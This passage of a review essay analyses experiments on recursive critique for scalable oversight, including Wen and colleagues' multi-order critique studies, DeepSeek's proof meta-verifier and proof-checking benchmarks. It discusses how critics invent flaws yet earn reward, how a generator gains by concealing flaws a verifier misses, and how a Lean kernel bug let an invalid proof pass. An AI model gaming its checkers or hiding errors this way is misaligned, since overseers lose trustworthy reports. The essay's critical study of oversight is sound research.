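| Graduate-level science questions | 50.5% | 52.0% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
| Following precise instructions | 61.6% | 72.1% | 77.8% | 90.8% |
| Competition mathematics | 71.7% | 75.0% | 86.7% | 90.0% |

In mathematics, the critic solved only 40 percent of the problems in one attempt, yet with its critiques the strong model improved from 71.7 to 75.0 percent. There were only 60 problems, so this improvement amounts to two more correct answers. The figures for sixteen attempts count a problem as solved if any attempt is right, so a person would still have to work out which attempt was right.

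Bad critiques could cancel the benefit. When Jin and colleagues reused critiques that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, the strong model solved 92.4 percent of the science questions within sixteen attempts. With critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, it solved 83.3 percent, slightly fewer than with no critique. But the researchers needed the correct answers to tell the two kinds of critique apart.

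They also didn't test how much the strong model would have improved by revising without a critique or by criticising its own answers. This matters because Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that critiques improved revisions only when the model chose the best of several critiques. Choosing the best of several revisions made without a critique seemed to work at least as well for a similar amount of computation.

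Jin and colleagues then trained strong models to reproduce the improvements without a critic. Accuracy at following instructions rose from 61.6 to 68.7 percent. On 121 science questions kept out of training, it rose from 38.2 to 42.7 percent, then fell to 39.3 percent by the end. They used only critiques that had led to a correct revision, which again requires known answers. Their results suggest that a weak critic can help a cooperative strong model, but don't show that the critic could detect whether the model had fixed its mistakes.

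### Models that answer better than they judge

Some models have a negative gap. Song and colleagues found that for the smallest models in their study, filtering usually left accuracy on mathematics problems unchanged or lowered it, even though these models could solve some of the problems.

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposes that models understand less than people who could produce equally good work. It tests understanding by asking models to pick the right answer from a list or to answer questions about their own output. A model could fit the proposal and still check better than it answers, if its advantage at checking is smaller than a person's. *The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (2024) gives an example in which GPT-4 answered a question correctly but misjudged the same answer when evaluating it, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that checking is easier.

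Designing a check can also be harder than applying one. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) points out that specifying what counts as correct is itself a generation task. In its experiments, model-written tests too often rejected correct solutions. It also cites a study in which models were better at writing expected results for software tests than at recognising which ones were correct.

### What a first-level gap implies about a second level

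Even if a model checks answers better than it writes them, critiques may not be easier for it to judge than answers, and none of the experiments above measured whether they are. Saunders and colleagues deliberately chose artificial tasks on which critiques were easier to evaluate than answers, so their results on those tasks can't show how common such tasks are.

Their work on summaries offers some indirect evidence. People comparing two critiques agreed with each other about 75 percent of the time, no more often than people comparing two summaries. This gives no sign that the critiques were easier to judge, though agreement is not the same as accuracy. McAleese and colleagues found that evaluators agreed more about critiques of code when they had a description of the hidden bug, which a supervisor of real work wouldn't have.

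The rule for overruling a vote also applies to overruling a C1 verdict. If C1 verdicts are right 60 percent of the time, a C2 should overrule one only if it is more than 1.5 times as likely to disagree with a wrong verdict as with a right one. If they are right 95 percent of the time, it must be more than 19 times as likely. So the same C2 could improve a weak critic's verdicts but make a strong critic's worse.

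The gap between how well a model checks and how well it answers can also shrink with repetition. Song and colleagues repeatedly had models filter their own answers and trained them on what remained, and the gain from filtering fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. A model may have nothing new to contribute after the first few checks, both in repeated filtering and in higher orders of critique, though the two processes are different.

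For some questions, such as how to solve climate change, Saunders and colleagues doubt that any form of assistance would be easier to evaluate than the answer itself.

A second level of critique can help even when there is no gap between checking and answering at the first. On trivia questions, a model that doesn't know a date can't reliably check it from memory. But if a C1 says the date is wrong and quotes an encyclopedia, the model has evidence it lacked when it judged the answer, and it can check whether the quotation is accurate and supports the objection.

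## Experiments that compare first, second and third-order critique

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) directly compared critiques of different orders to test whether critique gets easier at each higher order, as they hypothesized. In separate experiments, people judged other people's work, people judged the work of AI models, and models judged the work of models.

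An earlier version of the paper ends with the experiments on models and concludes that models struggle with higher-order critique. The third version, from May 2025, moves those experiments to an appendix and adds an experiment with weaker and stronger models.

### People judging other people's work

The 32 participants had bachelor's degrees, and most had worked full-time labelling data. They worked on five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. One set tested English reading, two came from China's university entrance exam, the Gaokao (maths and Chinese reading), and two from its civil service exam (visual puzzles and general reasoning).

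Each question went through three or four stages:

1. Several people answered the question and explained their reasoning.
2. C1 critics saw the question and two of the answers.
3. C2 critics saw all of that and two C1s.
4. For English reading and maths, C3 critics saw all of that and two C2s.

Critics could side with one, both or neither of the two latest pieces of work. They explained why, then gave their own answer to the question. Wen and colleagues assigned people to stages at random, so a C2 critic was on average no more able than the people whose work they judged. Participants could not look anything up and had no reason to mislead the critics.

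The May 2025 version reports these accuracies:

| Questions | Answers | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.11% | 58.13% | 60.94% | 67.19% |
| Gaokao maths | 66.29% | 82.50% | 90.62% | 93.75% |
| Gaokao Chinese reading | 71.56% | 78.65% | 84.38% | not tested |
| Visual puzzles | 65.00% | 75.00% | 79.69% | not tested |
| Civil service reasoning | 69.69% | 84.38% | 85.94% | not tested |

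Accuracy rose at every stage of every task. The average gain was 11.4 percentage points from answers to C1 and 4.6 points from C1 to C2. The gains from C2 to C3 amounted to four more questions correct in English and two more in maths.

The same version gives the average time per question and how confident people were in their answers, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Questions | Answers | C1 | C2 | C3 |
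|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 18.4 min, 3.07 | 17.0 min, 3.25 | 15.8 min, 3.52 | 14.2 min, 3.77 |
| Gaokao maths | 14.6 min, 3.20 | 14.6 min, 3.86 | 15.5 min, 3.98 | 14.1 min, 4.03 |
| Gaokao Chinese reading | 17.8 min, 3.82 | 13.9 min, 4.03 | 10.3 min, 4.08 | not tested |
| Visual puzzles | 16.7 min, 3.89 | 16.0 min, 4.21 | 15.0 min, 4.31 | not tested |
| Civil service reasoning | 16.3 min, 3.83 | 15.5 min, 4.03 | 12.6 min, 4.03 | not tested |

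A C2 took less time than a C1 in four of the five tasks, even though C2 critics had more to read. The average time fell from 15.4 minutes for a C1 to 13.8 for a C2. This is the study's most direct evidence that a higher level means less work for the judge, but the reduction applies only to the last person in the chain. In Chinese reading, a C2 took about 10 minutes, while the two answers and two C1s it relied on took another 63 minutes. That can still be worthwhile if an AI system does the earlier work.

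### Another level or another vote

A C2 critic has two answers and two C1s to draw on, while a C1 critic has only the answers. So C2s could be more accurate simply because more people have worked on the question by then.

To allow for this, Wen and colleagues compared C2s with votes that took the same number of contributions. Five contributions can be five answers, or two answers and three C1s, or two answers, two C1s and a C2. In the first two cases, the most common answer wins, and a random choice breaks ties. (The paper's formula for the number of votes doesn't give these whole numbers, but its worked example follows this method of counting.)

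The comparison with three C1s matters most. If the first two C1s agree, a third can't change the result of the vote, and if they disagree, the third usually decides the result. So the comparison shows whether someone who has read two critiques does better than a third critic who has read only the answers.

Suppose one of two answers is right and each C1 critic independently picks it 60 percent of the time. Two C1s will both be right 36 percent of the time and will disagree 48 percent of the time. If a C2 critic accepts the C1s' answer when they agree and picks the right answer 60 percent of the time when they disagree, its accuracy is 36 + 0.6 × 48 = 64.8 percent. The C2 is more accurate than a single C1 even though choosing between critiques was as hard as choosing between answers. A majority vote among three C1s is also right 64.8 percent of the time. The C2 can be more accurate than the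 vote only if it settles disagreements better than a third C1 would, or corrects two C1s that are both wrong.

The May 2025 version reports these results for five contributions:

| Questions | Vote among five answers | Vote among three C1s | One C2 | Advantage of C2 over the C1 vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 55.80% | 60.78% | 60.94% | 0.16 points |
| Gaokao maths | 81.81% | 86.61% | 90.62% | 4.01 points |
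| Gaokao Chinese reading | 79.69% | 84.38% | 84.38% | 0.00 points |
| Visual puzzles | 78.12% | 77.08% | 79.69% | 2.61 points |
| Civil service reasoning | 83.59% | 84.90% | 85.94% | 1.04 points |

Each question in a set of 64 is worth 1.56 percentage points, so the largest advantage, in maths, is between two and three questions. The standard error of a single accuracy near 85 percent is about 4.5 points, so another 64 questions of the same kind could easily give a result 4 or 5 points higher or lower.

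That overstates the uncertainty in the comparison, because both methods were tested on the same questions. Only questions that one method gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference between their scores. If there were six such questions in maths, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.8 points, roughly the size of the advantage.

The maths result is unconvincing even on the most favourable assumption, that the C2s corrected three questions the vote got wrong and spoiled none it got right. If neither method were better, each of the three questions would be equally likely to favour either one, so all three would favour the same one a quarter of the time.

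Pooling the five tasks makes the comparison slightly more informative. C2s beat the vote by an average of 1.56 points, or five questions out of 320. If the two methods differed on one question in ten, the standard error would be about 1.8 points, and the data would be compatible with C2s being anywhere from about 2 points worse than the vote to 5 points better. If C2s corrected five of the vote's wrong answers and changed none of its right ones, chance alone would produce a result that one-sided about one time in 16. Reliably detecting a true advantage of 1.56 points would take about 3,200 questions, ten times as many as Wen and colleagues used.

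The evidence is better for critique in general. C2s beat the vote among five answers in all five tasks, by 4.5 points on average. But a vote among three C1s provides 2.9 of those points, so most of the benefit comes from first-order critique.

The third order looks somewhat better. With seven contributions, the alternatives are seven answers, five C1s, three C2s or one C3:

| Questions | Vote among seven answers | Vote among five C1s | Vote among three C2s | One C3 |
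|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 57.03% | 63.28% | 63.02% | 67.19% |
| Gaokao maths | 85.94% | 88.28% | 91.15% | 93.75% |

The C3s did best in both tasks, but they beat the vote among C2s by less than three questions in English and less than two in maths. In English, the C2 vote was 0.26 points less accurate than the C1 vote. This isn't what the recursive hypothesis predicts, but the gap is far too small to count against it.

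Wen and colleagues also compare each critique with naive voting, which takes the most common answer among the items the critic judged and all earlier ones. C2s beat naive voting by 3 to 9 points, and Wen and colleagues conclude that critics contribute new insights instead of just tallying answers. But naive voting is a poor benchmark. At the first order it is a vote between two answers, so it picks one at random whenever they differ. At the second order it gives the two original answers as much weight as the two C1s, and it was less accurate than a single C1 in all five tasks.

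### What the scores measure

At every level, Wen and colleagues counted a critique as correct if it ended with the right answer to the original question. They didn't score whether a C2 critic had correctly judged the two C1s.

One of the paper's examples shows the difference. The task is to find which of four options does not illustrate, according to a text, the value of passing on traditional crafts. Option B mentions medical pottery, but the text mentions only kitchen pottery. Both C1s correctly choose B. In one of the example C2s, the critic endorses both C1s without finding any fault. In another, the critic points out that one C1's argument against option A doesn't work, but notes that this makes no difference because B is clearly right. The second critic critiqued the C1s better, but both C2s get the same score.

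Conversely, if both C1s choose B when the answer is C, a C2 critic can still get full marks by ignoring them and solving the problem from scratch. C2 and C3 critics can do this because they always see the question and the original answers. Participants answered between 49 and 72 percent of the questions correctly on their own, so they often didn't need the critiques.

The results show that people give better answers after reading more of other people's reasoning. They are weaker evidence that judging a critique is easier than judging an answer, and they don't show that someone who can't follow the work could rely on the critiques alone.

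### People judging critiques written by AI

The second experiment is closer to the situation scalable oversight is meant for, because Wen and colleagues chose questions on which AI models did better than the human participants. These were the last two multiple-choice questions from Gaokao maths papers and reading questions from an exam for university students of English. Two versions of the language model Qwen2.5, with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, wrote the answers and every critique except the highest-level one, which a person wrote.

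| Questions and model | People alone | AI answers | C1 by people | C2 by people | C3 by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 7B | 43.75% | 46.09% | 53.12% | 56.25% | 54.69% |
| Maths, 72B | 43.75% | 63.28% | 68.75% | 70.31% | 65.62% |
| English, 7B | 34.38% | 52.34% | 59.38% | 67.19% | 64.06% |
| English, 72B | 34.38% | 65.62% | 67.19% | 64.06% | 71.88% |

These figures come from the May 2025 version, in which people were less accurate with C3s than with C2s in three of the four settings. The percentages are consistent with 64 questions per setting, so people got one, three and two fewer questions right with C3s in those three settings, and five more in the fourth. Over all four settings, people got 159 of 256 questions right with C1s, 165 with C2s and 164 with C3s. These results don't support the claim that accuracy keeps rising, but they also don't show that it falls at the third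 order.

A supervisor also has to improve on the AI's own work. Copying the larger model's answers to the English questions would have scored 65.62 percent. People who wrote C1s of those answers scored 67.19 percent, which is one more correct answer out of 64.

People's lead over the AI shrank at the third order. Averaged over the four settings, people's C1s were 5.3 points more accurate than the AI answers they judged, their C2s were 5.3 points more accurate than the AI's C1s, and their C3s were 2.2 points more accurate than the AI's C2s. Wen and colleagues write that people consistently beat the AI's previous output, but their table includes two exceptions, one at the second order and one at the third. On average, the AI's critiques became more accurate at each order, which also helped people's scores.

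This experiment didn't include a comparison with votes that took the same effort, so it can't show whether adding another order of critique would be more useful than having another person write a first-order critique (C1).

Wen and colleagues also removed questions that a model always answered correctly or always answered incorrectly, because its outputs would all have been alike. This is reasonable for studying how critics resolve disagreement, but it excludes the errors a model makes every time, which are the ones an overseer most needs to catch.

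People's confidence didn't reliably follow their accuracy. On English questions with the smaller model, accuracy fell from C2 to C3 while confidence rose slightly. With the larger model, C3s were the most accurate, but people felt least sure of them. In their discussion of wider impacts, Wen and colleagues warn that recursive critique could create false confidence in oversight, and that someone could design answers to get past a chain of critiques.

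The times are also hard to interpret. On the maths questions, a C3 of the smaller model's work took 17 minutes on average and a C1 took 23. For the larger model's work, the time fell only from 25 minutes for a C1 to 23 for a C3, and on the English questions C3s took about as long as C1s. Many of these averages exceed the official limit of 20 minutes per question, because Wen and colleagues enforced it only through deadlines for whole packages of work.

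### Models judging models

Wen and colleagues also had a range of models carry out every stage, using five sets of questions. Critiques of any order mostly failed to improve on the accuracy of the original answers.

They looked more closely at Gemma2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B on difficult questions, meaning those that the model sometimes got right but in less than 70 percent of attempts. Both the earlier version and the appendix of the May 2025 version contain these figures:

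| Questions | Gemma2 C1 | Gemma2 C2 | Gemma2 C3 | Qwen2.5 C1 | Qwen2.5 C2 | Qwen2.5 C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 26.14% | 26.90% | 27.32% | 34.56% | 35.19% | 35.89% |
| Graduate-level science | 24.43% | 22.60% | 22.63% | 23.84% | 23.30% | 24.26% |
| Common misconceptions | 39.98% | 34.67% | 37.26% | 39.57% | 37.87% | 38.66% |
| Broad knowledge and reasoning | 32.95% | 32.24% | 31.79% | 35.50% | 35.78% | 36.83% |
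| Yes-or-no reading questions | 32.59% | 29.67% | 32.44% | 27.14% | 26.53% | 28.16% |

C2s were less accurate than C1s in seven of the ten comparisons. C3s recovered some of the loss and were more accurate than C1s in five of the ten. Wen and colleagues describe Qwen2.5 as improving at each stage, but it did so on only two of the five sets. On the yes-or-no questions, every critic in the table was less accurate than random guessing would be.

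Selecting difficult questions also makes critiques look more useful than they are. A model that usually answers a question correctly may have an unlucky run, which puts that question in the difficult set and lowers the score for answers. This bad luck affects the critics' verdicts less, so they can look like an improvement.

The clearest evidence of what went wrong is in the results by input. For each critique, Wen and colleagues recorded whether the two items it judged were both right, both wrong or one of each. The appendix of the May 2025 version gives these accuracies, which also appear in the earlier version:

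| Model and order | One right, one wrong | Both right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 9B, C1 | 42.3% | 64.3% | 13.6% |
| Gemma2 9B, C2 | 46.5% | 89.8% | 4.8% |
| Gemma2 9B, C3 | 51.1% | 92.8% | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, C1 | 55.5% | 98.4% | 1.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, C2 | 55.7% | 97.1% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, C3 | 52.3% | 98.9% | 1.3% |

A critic can help most when one item is right and the other is wrong. In those cases, neither model did much better at any order than the 50 percent expected from choosing at random. When both items were wrong, Qwen2.5 almost never found the right answer. Gemma2 found it 13.6 percent of the time at the first order but only 2.7 percent at the third.

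Gemma2 often departs from the answers it is given, which helps when most of them are wrong, whether or not it can tell which ones are. This explains why it could look like a good critic on hard questions. Suppose that out of 100 pairs of answers, both are right in 10, one is right in 25 and neither is right in 65. The answers are 22.5 percent accurate on average, and at the rates in the table, Gemma2's C1s would be 25.8 percent accurate. On easier questions, where both answers are right in 60 pairs, one is right in 20 and neither is right in 20, the same rates would lower accuracy from 70 percent to about 50 percent.

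At higher orders, Gemma2 disagreed with its inputs less often, so it changed fewer right answers to wrong ones and corrected fewer wrong answers. It may have given more weight to earlier verdicts. But the questions also changed from level to level. A question that two C1 critics both got wrong is probably harder than a typical question that two first attempts both got wrong, so some of the fall from 13.6 to 2.7 percent would happen even if the model judged every level the same way.

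The instructions probably encouraged deference too. They told C1 models to identify which person's answer was correct, which suggests that one of them was, whereas the guidelines for people explicitly allowed them to reject both. The instructions for C3s included a worked example that justified its answer by noting that both reviewers and both judges agreed. A model that followed this example closely would repeat any error the lower levels shared.

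Both models date from 2024 and are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so these results are a poor guide to how well current models can critique. The results do show that average accuracy can hide a critic's main weakness. Qwen2.5's scores changed little from one order to the next, but it almost never corrected an error that appeared in both of its inputs.

### Weaker critics and stronger models

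The experiment added in the May 2025 version varied the strength of the critic relative to the model it judged. Higher-order critiques helped when a weaker model criticised a stronger one, but direct critique (C1) worked better when the critic was the stronger model.

This result is more encouraging for oversight than the reverse would be, because the supervisor is usually weaker. It also suggests that the best number of levels depends on who is judging. Other critiques may point out problems that a weak critic would have missed, but a strong critic may already see those problems, and reading the critiques could distract it more than it helps.

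Wen and colleagues show this result in graphs without the underlying numbers, so its size and statistical uncertainty are harder to assess than those of the human results. The task was also narrower, because at each order the model only had to say which of two items was better, without giving an answer of its own. Some of the models had only 0.5 billion parameters and occasionally failed to follow the instructions, so Wen and colleagues started each reply with a sentence saying that the model would carefully analyse which item was better.

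A critic that can only choose between two items can't correct a pair of wrong answers, however many levels of critique there are. A second-order critic (C2) can change the outcome only if the two first-order critics (C1s) prefer different answers. When they disagree, the C2 does better than a single C1 if it picks the better critique more than half the time. But it could do that and still do worse than a third C1 asked to settle the same disagreement, so beating a single C1 would not be enough to show that critiques are easier to judge than answers.

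### Why people did better than models

Wen and colleagues suggest three reasons why recursive critique helped people. The first is that each new level moves attention away from details and towards more abstract principles of evaluation. The experiments don't test this explanation, and the crafts question doesn't fit it well, because the critics at both orders settle the question with the same detail, the difference between kitchen pottery and medical pottery.

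Their second explanation is that earlier critiques organise the material, so a critic can build on previous analysis. This fits the shorter times for C2s. It would also explain why critiques are more useful to people than to a model that only follows them. But people might also save time by accepting what earlier critics agreed on. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could plant an error that both C1s repeat and measure how often C2 critics notice it.

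The third explanation is that people are better at comparing two things than at judging one by itself. This could explain the large improvement from answers to C1s, since answering a question doesn't involve comparing other people's work. But it can't easily explain the improvement from C1s to C2s, because C1 critics were already comparing two answers.

Wen and colleagues recommend training models to identify the errors that matter instead of adding up earlier verdicts. They also recommend keeping the critiques diverse. If two C1s come from the same model and contain the same mistake, a C2 critic has no disagreement to investigate. They leave open how many levels are worth having and how quickly the benefits diminish.

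### Replications

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the comparison with people. The nearest later work is a 2026 experiment by Jin and colleagues in which a weak model's critiques helped a stronger model improve its answers. It used only first-order critiques, and the stronger model decided what to do with them, so it doesn't test whether a C2 is easier to produce than a C1. Jin and colleagues propose combining weak critiques with debate, supervision of individual steps or verifiers, and they want better ways to estimate a critique's quality. A second-order critic could provide such an estimate, but they don't test one.

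A replication could also fix the scoring. Participants would see two C1s that experts had already checked, and would both answer the question and say which objections were valid. Some would see the original work, and others would see only the critiques and the passages they cite. Comparing the two groups would show whether critics can rely on critiques when they can't assess the work themselves.

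## Working systems that check their own checkers

A critic can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, which made the accuracies in the experiments by Wen and colleagues hard to interpret. This is a bigger problem in training, because a model rewarded only for its verdicts can support them with invented flaws and not be penalized. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, met this problem while training a model to check mathematical proofs, and added a second-order critic to fix it (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeekMath-V2*).

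### Training a critic of critics

DeepSeek wanted a model that could write olympiad-level proofs in ordinary mathematical language. Rewarding correct final answers isn't enough, because a flawed argument can reach the right answer and many proof problems have no final answer. DeepSeek therefore trained a verifier to read a proof, describe its flaws (C1) and score it. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a proof with minor errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error gets 0.

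To train its verifier, DeepSeek collected 17,503 contest problems, had one of its models write proofs and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the mathematicians' score, as long as its response had the required format.

Suppose again that a 200-step proof has a fatal flaw in step 17. If a verifier objects to step 30, which is sound, and scores the proof 0, it still gets the full reward. Training doesn't correct the false objection, and anyone who relies on that objection to repair the proof will change the wrong step.

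To prevent this, mathematicians rated a set of the verifier's critiques, and DeepSeek trained a meta-verifier on their ratings. The meta-verifier reads the problem, the proof and the critique, then writes a critique of the critique (C2). It gives 1 if every reported flaw is real, 0.5 if only some are and 0 if none are. (A critique also drops to 0.5 if it is badly worded or its score doesn't fit the flaws it reports.) DeepSeek then continued training the verifier with a reward that multiplies three parts:

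reward = format × score × meta-score

For a proof with a fatal flaw and a critique in the right format, the rewards are:

| The verifier's critique | Score part | Meta-score | Reward without the meta-verifier | Reward with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores the proof 0 and names only real flaws | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Scores it 0 and names one real and one invented flaw | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Scores it 0 and names only invented flaws | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
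| Scores it 1 and reports no flaw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows a limit of the meta-verifier. It is instructed to accept any critique that reports no errors, even if the proof contains obvious ones. A critique that wrongly reports no errors earns no reward here only because mathematicians have already scored the proof.

On proofs kept out of training, the average meta-score of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its proof scores were just as accurate. But the meta-verifier produced those meta-scores, and training had rewarded the verifier for raising them. Part of the rise could come from false objections that the meta-verifier accepts as valid. The verifier could also raise its meta-score by reporting only its highest-confidence objection, since the meta-verifier deducts nothing for omitted flaws.

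Mathematicians did check other parts of the system. They provided the scores used to measure the accuracy that stayed level, and they graded the final model's contest proofs. Neither check shows what share of the verifier's objections were real after the extra training.

DeepSeek next used the verifier to train a generator that writes a proof and then critiques it. The verifier's score for the proof makes up 76 percent of the reward, and the accuracy of the self-critique makes up 24 percent. This reward favors admitting a fatal flaw only if the verifier detects the flaw. In that case, the generator gets 0.24 for reporting the flaw accurately and 0 for claiming the proof is right. If the verifier misses the flaw, the generator gets 0.76 for reporting it and the full reward of 1 for claiming the proof is right.

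### Labelling proofs without mathematicians

As the generator improved, its errors became subtler and mathematicians took longer to find them. In the last two rounds of training, DeepSeek replaced their labels with an automatic procedure:

1. The verifier writes n separate critiques of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier assesses each critique that reports a flaw m times, and the critique counts as confirmed if a majority of those assessments agree with it.
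3. If at least k of the critiques with the lowest score are confirmed, the proof gets that score.
4. If no critique survives as a valid objection, the proof gets a score of 1. In all other cases, DeepSeek discards the proof or sends it to a mathematician.

The meta-verifier makes it practical to ask for many critiques. If one critique in 20 of a sound proof invents a flaw, the chance that at least one of 16 critiques does so is 56 percent, and a rule that rejected every proof with an objection would reject most sound proofs. If each assessment by the meta-verifier identifies an invented flaw 80 percent of the time, a majority of five independent assessments would identify it 94 percent of the time. The chance that any false objection among the 16 critiques is confirmed would then fall below 5 percent.

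Requesting more critiques makes missed flaws less likely. If each critique of a flawed proof has a 20 percent chance of finding the flaw, 16 independent critiques all miss it only 3 percent of the time. The meta-verifier doesn't add to this protection, because it never assesses a critique that reports no flaws. Extra critiques also help only with flaws the verifier can recognise. If one flawed proof in ten has a flaw the verifier can't recognise, at least a tenth of the flawed proofs will enter the training data as correct ones, no matter how many critiques DeepSeek requests.

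Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but they don't quantify the agreement or state the values of n, m and k they used.

For each hard contest problem, the final model started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 critiques of each. It then rewrote the best proofs to fix the reported flaws, stopping when one proof passed all 64 critiques or after 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the results. The model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. It also solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and four from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad plus part of a fifth.

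All the proofs of fully solved problems passed all 64 critiques, and the model usually identified the real flaws in the other proofs. This is good evidence that the verifier works on contest problems, even though a single model both wrote and checked the proofs. It is much weaker evidence for a second level of critique, because DeepSeek didn't train a comparable model without the meta-verifier, so how much the meta-verifier contributed to the 118 points is unknown.

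### Whether reported flaws are easier to check than to find

Shao and colleagues write that reviewing the flaws a verifier reports is easier than finding flaws from scratch, and that models learn to do it from fewer examples. If so, the gap in the argument from easier verification would close for this task. Judging a proof consists mostly of looking for flaws, so a judge would need less effort to assess an objection than the proof unaided.

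They don't back this up with an experiment. A direct test would train the same model on equal numbers of examples of each task and compare its accuracy at finding flaws with its accuracy at confirming them. The claim is plausible for objections, since a critique that names step 17 leaves one step to examine. But DeepSeek also made the meta-verifier's task easier by leaving out the hardest part, deciding whether a verdict of "no flaws" is justified.

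A reported flaw may also be real but unimportant. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models check proofs of undergraduate and doctoral-level mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example by treating a conventional omission as an error. Anyone can confirm that a proof leaves out a step, but deciding whether a competent reader could fill it in requires knowing the subject.

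### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Kong and colleagues' test also measures how often models give right verdicts for wrong reasons. Experts decided whether each of 888 model-written proofs was valid and located the errors in the invalid ones. Other models then judged the same proofs and explained their verdicts. The researchers scored each response twice, first on the verdict alone and then on whether both the verdict and the explanation matched the experts' analysis.

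| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% |

About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections had wrong or incomplete reasons. Across all 11 models in the study, the share of invalid proofs rejected fell by an average of 12.3 percentage points when the reasons also had to be right. So DeepSeek's worry about invented flaws also applies to models that other companies trained.

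Kong and colleagues then trained a 35-billion-parameter verifier and tested it on 94 proofs kept out of training. Before training, it rejected 51.6 percent of the invalid proofs. It rejected 67.3 percent after training with a reward for correct verdicts alone, and 72.1 percent when the reward also depended on its reasons. This suggests that a second-order critic can improve verdicts as well as explanations, but the difference between the two rewards is fewer than five proofs.

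Their finished system runs the verifier eight times and accepts a proof only if all eight runs accept it. A single run rejected 77.0 percent of invalid proofs and accepted 81.4 percent of valid ones. If the runs had made their mistakes independently, all eight would have missed fewer than 1 in 100,000 invalid proofs, and the system would have accepted only 19 percent of valid ones. In fact, all eight missed 15 percent of invalid proofs, and the system accepted 79.4 percent of valid ones. The runs were mostly making the same mistakes on the same proofs, which is a problem for any procedure that relies on repeated sampling to find missed flaws.

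Being good at writing proofs doesn't solve this problem. Kong and colleagues used 31 problems to test models on both proving and verifying. Models that wrote better proofs were also better at rejecting invalid ones (a rank correlation of 0.78), but they were hardly better at verification overall (0.21), partly because some of them rejected too many valid proofs. GPT-5.5 rarely made faulty inferences in its own proofs, yet 74 of the 112 invalid proofs it accepted contained a faulty inference.

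### Critics that have seen the answer

Kong and colleagues scored the explanations using gpt-oss-120b as a meta-verifier, which they gave the experts' analysis of each proof. It agreed with human graders 96.7 percent of the time, although the same model caught fewer than 40 percent of the invalid proofs when it judged them unaided. These results show that a critique is much easier to judge with prior knowledge of where the flaw is, which DeepSeek's meta-verifier doesn't have.

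Known answers can still be useful during training. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) observe that a model often can't find the flaw in a wrong solution until it sees a correct one to compare it with. They let a model write critiques with the correct solution in view, then train another copy to write similar critiques without it. This produces a better first-order critic without using a second-order critic.

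In the test, a generator solves a problem, the verifier accepts the solution or explains what is wrong, and the generator tries again, for up to 20 rounds. On hard mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter generator reached 27.4 percent accuracy with the trained verifier and 20.6 percent with an untrained one. On the hardest science questions, it reached 21.0 percent with the trained verifier and 2.1 percent with the untrained one. The untrained verifier's scores kept rising from round to round while accuracy did not improve. A trained verifier half the generator's size was almost as useful as one of equal size, raising accuracy on the hard mathematics problems to 26.4 percent, which is encouraging for supervision by weaker models.

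Wu and Raghunathan also tried DeepSeek's approach of rewarding the verifier based on a meta-verifier's scores, and found that it had little effect. They didn't have DeepSeek's meta-verifier, so they used GPT-5.2, which may have been a poor substitute. The difference in tasks may also explain the result, since their problems had final answers and DeepSeek's required complete proofs. But the result does show that adding a meta-verifier isn't enough by itself to produce a better verifier.

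### Proof checkers that test every step

For some mathematical work, a program can replace the judging model. *ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) did this for part of each solution to 50 olympiad combinatorics problems. The solver had to write a proof, which a language model graded, and give an explicit object, such as a colouring of a grid, which a program checked. When a highly graded proof came with an object that failed the check, the proof often had a hidden gap, such as asserting that a suitable object exists without specifying it.

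A program can check an entire proof written in a formal language such as Lean. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel makes the final check and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. The kernel accepts a proof only after examining every step, so its acceptance doesn't depend on the author's honesty and is much stronger evidence than a critic's failure to find a flaw.

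According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model on October 6, 2026, and withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. None came with Lean code. Lean's kernel would have rejected the faulty step, and the two dependent papers would not have inherited the error.

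The kernel is itself a program that somebody has to trust. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof, produced with the help of AI, of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted the proof, but de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that it was invalid and exploited a bug in the kernel. Nanoda, a separately written checker, also accepted it because of an unrelated bug in the version Kumar used. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its developer had copied that part of the design.

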